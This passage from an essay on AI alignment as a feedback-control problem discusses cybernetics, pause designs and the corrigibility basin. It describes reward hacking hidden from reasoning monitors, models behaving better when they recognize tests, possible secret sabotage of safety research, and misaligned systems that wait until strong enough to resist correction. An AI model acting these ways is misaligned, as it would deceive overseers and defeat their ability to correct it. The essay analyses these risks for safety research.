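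*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that penalized the model's reasoning and didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading, became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacks stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

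A developer who counted only the suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. These figures do not require the model to have planned to deceive anyone. They also give Pope some support, because the problem has a simple engineering fix: developers can avoid applying such penalties to the reasoning. Google follows that policy. It resembles the planner's commitment to zero inflation, because developers give up a correction that looks useful today to keep a sensor they will need later.

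Some models may also be able to shape their reasoning deliberately. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. A model could use this ability to mislead a monitor, although having the ability doesn't show that it would do so.

Deception of this kind would be especially damaging in a model that helps operate the controller. Anthropic's automated researchers already look for ways to correct known alignment failures, and a model that secretly did this work badly would weaken the whole loop.

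A model could also make its test scores misleading by behaving better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the cases it takes to be real and in 5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 20% of tests, the measured rate is 33%. If a later version recognizes 80%, the measured rate falls to 12%, although the model would be just as dangerous in real use. Better values could produce the same fall, so evaluators can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. The gap between 40% and 5% also wouldn't prove that the model is trying to influence its developers, because it might just behave differently in situations it considers fictional.

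This makes encouraging results harder to interpret. Google found that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. But a good score is strong evidence only if the model would act the same way when it believed the opportunity was real. To check that, developers need to measure how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about being tested, as well as how often it misbehaves. They could give it the same task twice, described once as a test and once as ordinary work, but the comparison works only if the model believes both descriptions.

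## Can people go on correcting a system that becomes more capable than they are?

Doubts about whether people can keep up with their machines are older than AI alignment. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised them in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that people could lose control of machines just by reacting too slowly, as a driver may see a wall too late to brake before hitting it. He thought people could probably understand any machine they built eventually, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task.

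Wiener also pointed out that human action is a feedback process, so it needs information as well as strength. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, but they can't stand up because they can't feel their body's position. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory owner sets a bottle plant to maximum output and goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

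Wiener's advice is almost the opposite of Millidge's. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, its owners had better be quite sure they gave it the purpose they really want. Millidge thinks relying on this is hopeless for a self-improving AI system. If both are right, people shouldn't start a machine they can't correct in time.

### How many responses a controller needs

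A controller can also fail because it has too few responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a limit of this kind, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby imagined a game in which one player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome of each pair. In the simplest case, a given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. With 100 disturbances and 10 responses, the second player can then produce a given outcome for at most 10 disturbances, one with each response, so the 100 disturbances lead to at least 10 different outcomes. Holding the outcome constant would take 100 responses.

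The amount of information a controller can receive and send also limits what it can control. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits of information a day. The general's ten signallers can together pass on only 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the divisions' total. Even with perfect reports, the general could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. People who oversee a fast AI system face the same limit if it produces more work than they can read.

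The law is consistent with Millidge's thermostat, even though the air in a house has vastly more possible states than a thermostat has settings. Ashby also covered the case in which one response gives the same outcome for several disturbances. If it does so for k of them, the minimum number of outcomes falls to 100/(10k), so a single outcome becomes possible when k is 10. Nearly all the ways air can swirl around a house give the same temperature, so k is enormous and "on" and "off" are enough. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn, notes that a popular version of the law, which requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, ignores this effect and is false in general. A bacterium, for example, can find food and avoid poison in a complex environment with only two actions: making random movements more often or less often.

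A simple controller can therefore steer a complicated system, as long as most of the complexity doesn't affect the quantity it regulates. But the controller doesn't protect against other problems, so a thermostat will hold a house at 20 degrees even while the rooms fill with carbon monoxide. The things that can cool a house also stay much the same, whereas a more capable model has more ways to cause harm, so its overseers may need more responses as it improves.

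*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) argues that overseers need to cover only the range of behaviour that a system actually shows, not everything it could conceivably do. In some experiments, weaker models have successfully supervised the training of stronger ones. The paper classes this as teaching rather than as an exception to Ashby's law, because the supervisor only has to push training in a useful direction. Guarding is harder, because a guard has to tell apart all the kinds of behaviour that matter. A weak model's success as a teacher is therefore poor evidence that it would make a good guard.

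### Stopping the clock

The physicist Anthony Aguirre combines the worries about speed and complexity in *Control Inversion* (2025). He defines meaningful control of an AI system as the ability to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that people could not have this control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, even if it were perfectly aligned.

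Its central analogy is a chief executive who lives 50 times more slowly than the company. One eight-hour night for the executive is 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks, for the company. The staff mean well, but they can't wait that long for every decision, so they find ways to work around the executive. Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 435*, finds the analogy quite persuasive.

The simple loop from the first section, where the error grows by 10% a step, shows how this affects a controller. To stop the error growing, a controller that acts at every step has to remove about 9% of the error it finds each time. One that acts once every 50 steps finds an error 117 times as large as the one it left, so it has to remove more than 99% of it.

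But the analogy assumes that the company keeps working while its executive sleeps, whereas developers may be able to stop an AI system while they check it. Yudkowsky described such a design in the security dialogue published by MIRI. He had once proposed measuring how fast an AI system was improving, in case of a breakthrough while it ran overnight. When someone replied that it was unlikely to improve that fast, Yudkowsky answered that developers shouldn't have to guess, because they have written the wrong code if a certain speed of improvement would make the system dangerous.

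In his design, the system suspends itself once it has improved by more than a set amount, and stays suspended until a programmer has validated the progress. It must also get an operator's approval before using new capabilities. Because the system waits for approval, the operator can take as long as necessary, whereas an operator who had to veto a change in time might be too slow.

Millidge similarly proposes pausing to test the system, but the pause comes after each round of self-improvement. If one round brings a far larger jump than earlier ones, Millidge's tests come after the jump, while Yudkowsky's threshold should stop the system partway through. *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* also has a fallback for systems that nobody can pause. Millidge expects self-improvement to take weeks or months if it involves a lot of retraining, which would leave time for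 people to take part. That may well be true, but Yudkowsky wants to avoid relying on assumptions of this kind.

Both designs deal with delay, but neither gives the programmer a way to judge what the system has become. They also need a reliable measure of improvement and a way to suspend the system that it can't evade. Yudkowsky accepts that the design could still fail because of some other mistake. Developers must also be willing to wait, and Aguirre argues that competition and the economic pressure to delegate work to AI systems will discourage them from waiting.

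### A narrow margin that people understood

A pause also has to come early enough. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates how narrow the safe range can be with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each generation of neutrons is larger than the last and dies away if it is smaller.

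On 2 December, Fermi let each generation of neutrons reach 100.06% of the size of the one before. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000 times, and then Fermi shut the reactor down. The reactor would have run out of control at about 100.65%.

The margin exists because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65%, emerge seconds later than the rest. Below the margin, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, which gives people time to move a control rod. Above it, the reaction can double in a fraction of a second. An experimenter who didn't know this and raised the figure one percentage point at a time could have gone from 99.9%, where the pile is only warm, straight to 100.9%, which is above the margin.

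Fermi's control rod was a wooden plank with a sheet of cadmium nailed to it, which fits Millidge's claim that controllers can be simple. But Fermi understood the reaction well enough to announce in advance that the next movement of the rod would make the readings climb without levelling off. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are very far from that level of understanding. They also admit that Fermi could have been wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb were wrong to treat one form of lithium in its fuel as inert, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they expected.

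Nobody has shown that self-improving AI has a threshold like this. If it does, developers can't safely find it by going slightly past it and then correcting.

### Would a nearly corrigible model help?

Millidge would start from a corrigible model, which helps its overseers correct it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such a model would tend to become more corrigible over time. Even if it knew its overseers' preferences only roughly, it could work out that they would like it to know those preferences better. It would therefore help them improve it and would build successors with the same aim. Developers would then only have to get close enough for the remaining errors to shrink. Christiano called the set of good enough starting points a basin of attraction, like a valley in which a ball rolls to the bottom from any side.

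A toy version of such a basin is a rule that squares the error at every round. An error of 0.9 falls to about 0.03 after five rounds, while an error of 1.1 grows to about 21, because the edge of the basin is at 1. Christiano's claim is conditional on the system never jumping to a completely different part of the landscape. In the model in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, losing control means falling into a second stable state. Because of the gap between the two states, undoing the change that caused the fall may not be enough to bring the system back.

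The AI researcher Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that developers will run out of useful feedback before they reach the bottom of the valley. His example is a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. The tests soon reveal leaks and drag, which are easy to fix. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, which the lake can't reproduce. Careful builders can still succeed by estimating the greatest stress that waves could cause, working out how strong each part has to be, and testing the parts separately. Builders who only fix what goes wrong on the lake won't make the ship strong enough.

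For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. A habit of deferring to people might last until the system examines the habit and rejects it. Developers can train away the bad behaviour they see, but Gillen argues that they can't tell whether this removes the cause or only teaches the model to pass the tests. This worry is reasonable, given the earlier finding that training on near-copies of a test improved the score on that test but not on wider audits.

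Suppose a ship has 100 faults, of which 60 show up on the lake and 40 only in a storm. If each round of testing on the lake removes half of the remaining visible faults, about one is left after six rounds. The tests then find almost nothing, but the ship still has all 40 hidden faults.

The usual reply is that every fault found still lowers the risk, and that better tests and tools for looking inside models would find more of them. Gillen agrees, but expects the benefit to level off quickly. If each fault in the example has an independent 5% chance of sinking the ship in a storm, fixing all the visible ones raises its chance of survival from 0.6% to 13%, which is a large improvement but still leaves the ship too dangerous to sail. If only two faults were hidden, fixing the rest would raise the chance to 90%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many dangerous faults escape the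 tests. Gillen tried to estimate this by imagining how different designs could pass every test and fail later, and concluded that the approach is almost certain to fail, but acknowledges that deliberately searching for flaws could exaggerate the risk.

One reader asked why the AI system couldn't warn its developers as the problems began to appear. Gillen accepted that it sometimes could, but thought most such changes would be sudden, because people who notice that they don't endorse a habit usually notice all at once. The reader answered that people often take years to change a habit after rejecting it, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen agreed that religion was a decent analogy, with the developers as a pastor who sometimes wins back a doubter. This leaves some room for correction during the change, but how much depends on how quickly an AI system revises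 its own motives, which nobody has measured in the kind of system Gillen has in mind.

The AI researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, partly because an almost corrigible system should help its developers make it fully corrigible. After discussions with Gillen, Harms concluded that describing this as a basin obscures a serious difficulty. Two systems can be almost equally corrigible but work very differently. The last improvement might require a new architecture, and so large a change could produce a system that no longer helps developers correct it. Harms now also expects developers to stop getting useful feedback early on unless they have a much better theory of how AI minds work. He still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values as a whole, because developers have a better chance of recovering from a near miss.

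### Goals that were wrong from the start

The argument so far has mostly concerned errors that grow, and a reader of Millidge's essay objected that this misrepresents the pessimists. They expect the first system to have the wrong goals already, rather than to start slightly misaligned and produce successors that stray further and further. In their view, it will accept correction only because it is too weak to gain anything by resisting. As it becomes more capable, it will realize that it could pursue its goals better without people in the way. The reader disagreed with the pessimists, though, and put the chance that future AI systems will do what they say, and care about what they claim to care about, at about 67%.

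In this scenario, the error in the system's goals stays constant, but it doesn't affect behaviour until the system is capable enough to act on those goals. Behavioural tests measure no error before then, so the controller has nothing to correct, however often it measures. Pausing after each round doesn't help if the system passes every round before the last. A perfect record would be weak evidence of alignment, because a misaligned system that waits to act would produce the same record as a well-aligned one. Developers would need to detect the system's goals, perhaps by inspecting its internals, or test how it behaves when it believes it could misbehave undetected. The second option is harder if the system can recognize tests.

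The prediction is difficult to refute, but it depends on a system going almost directly from too weak to benefit from resistance to too skilled to be caught. If capability rises gradually, some models should try to deceive or disobey their developers while they are still bad at it, and tests could catch them. Developers could then correct the problem, though they might also train later models to hide it better.
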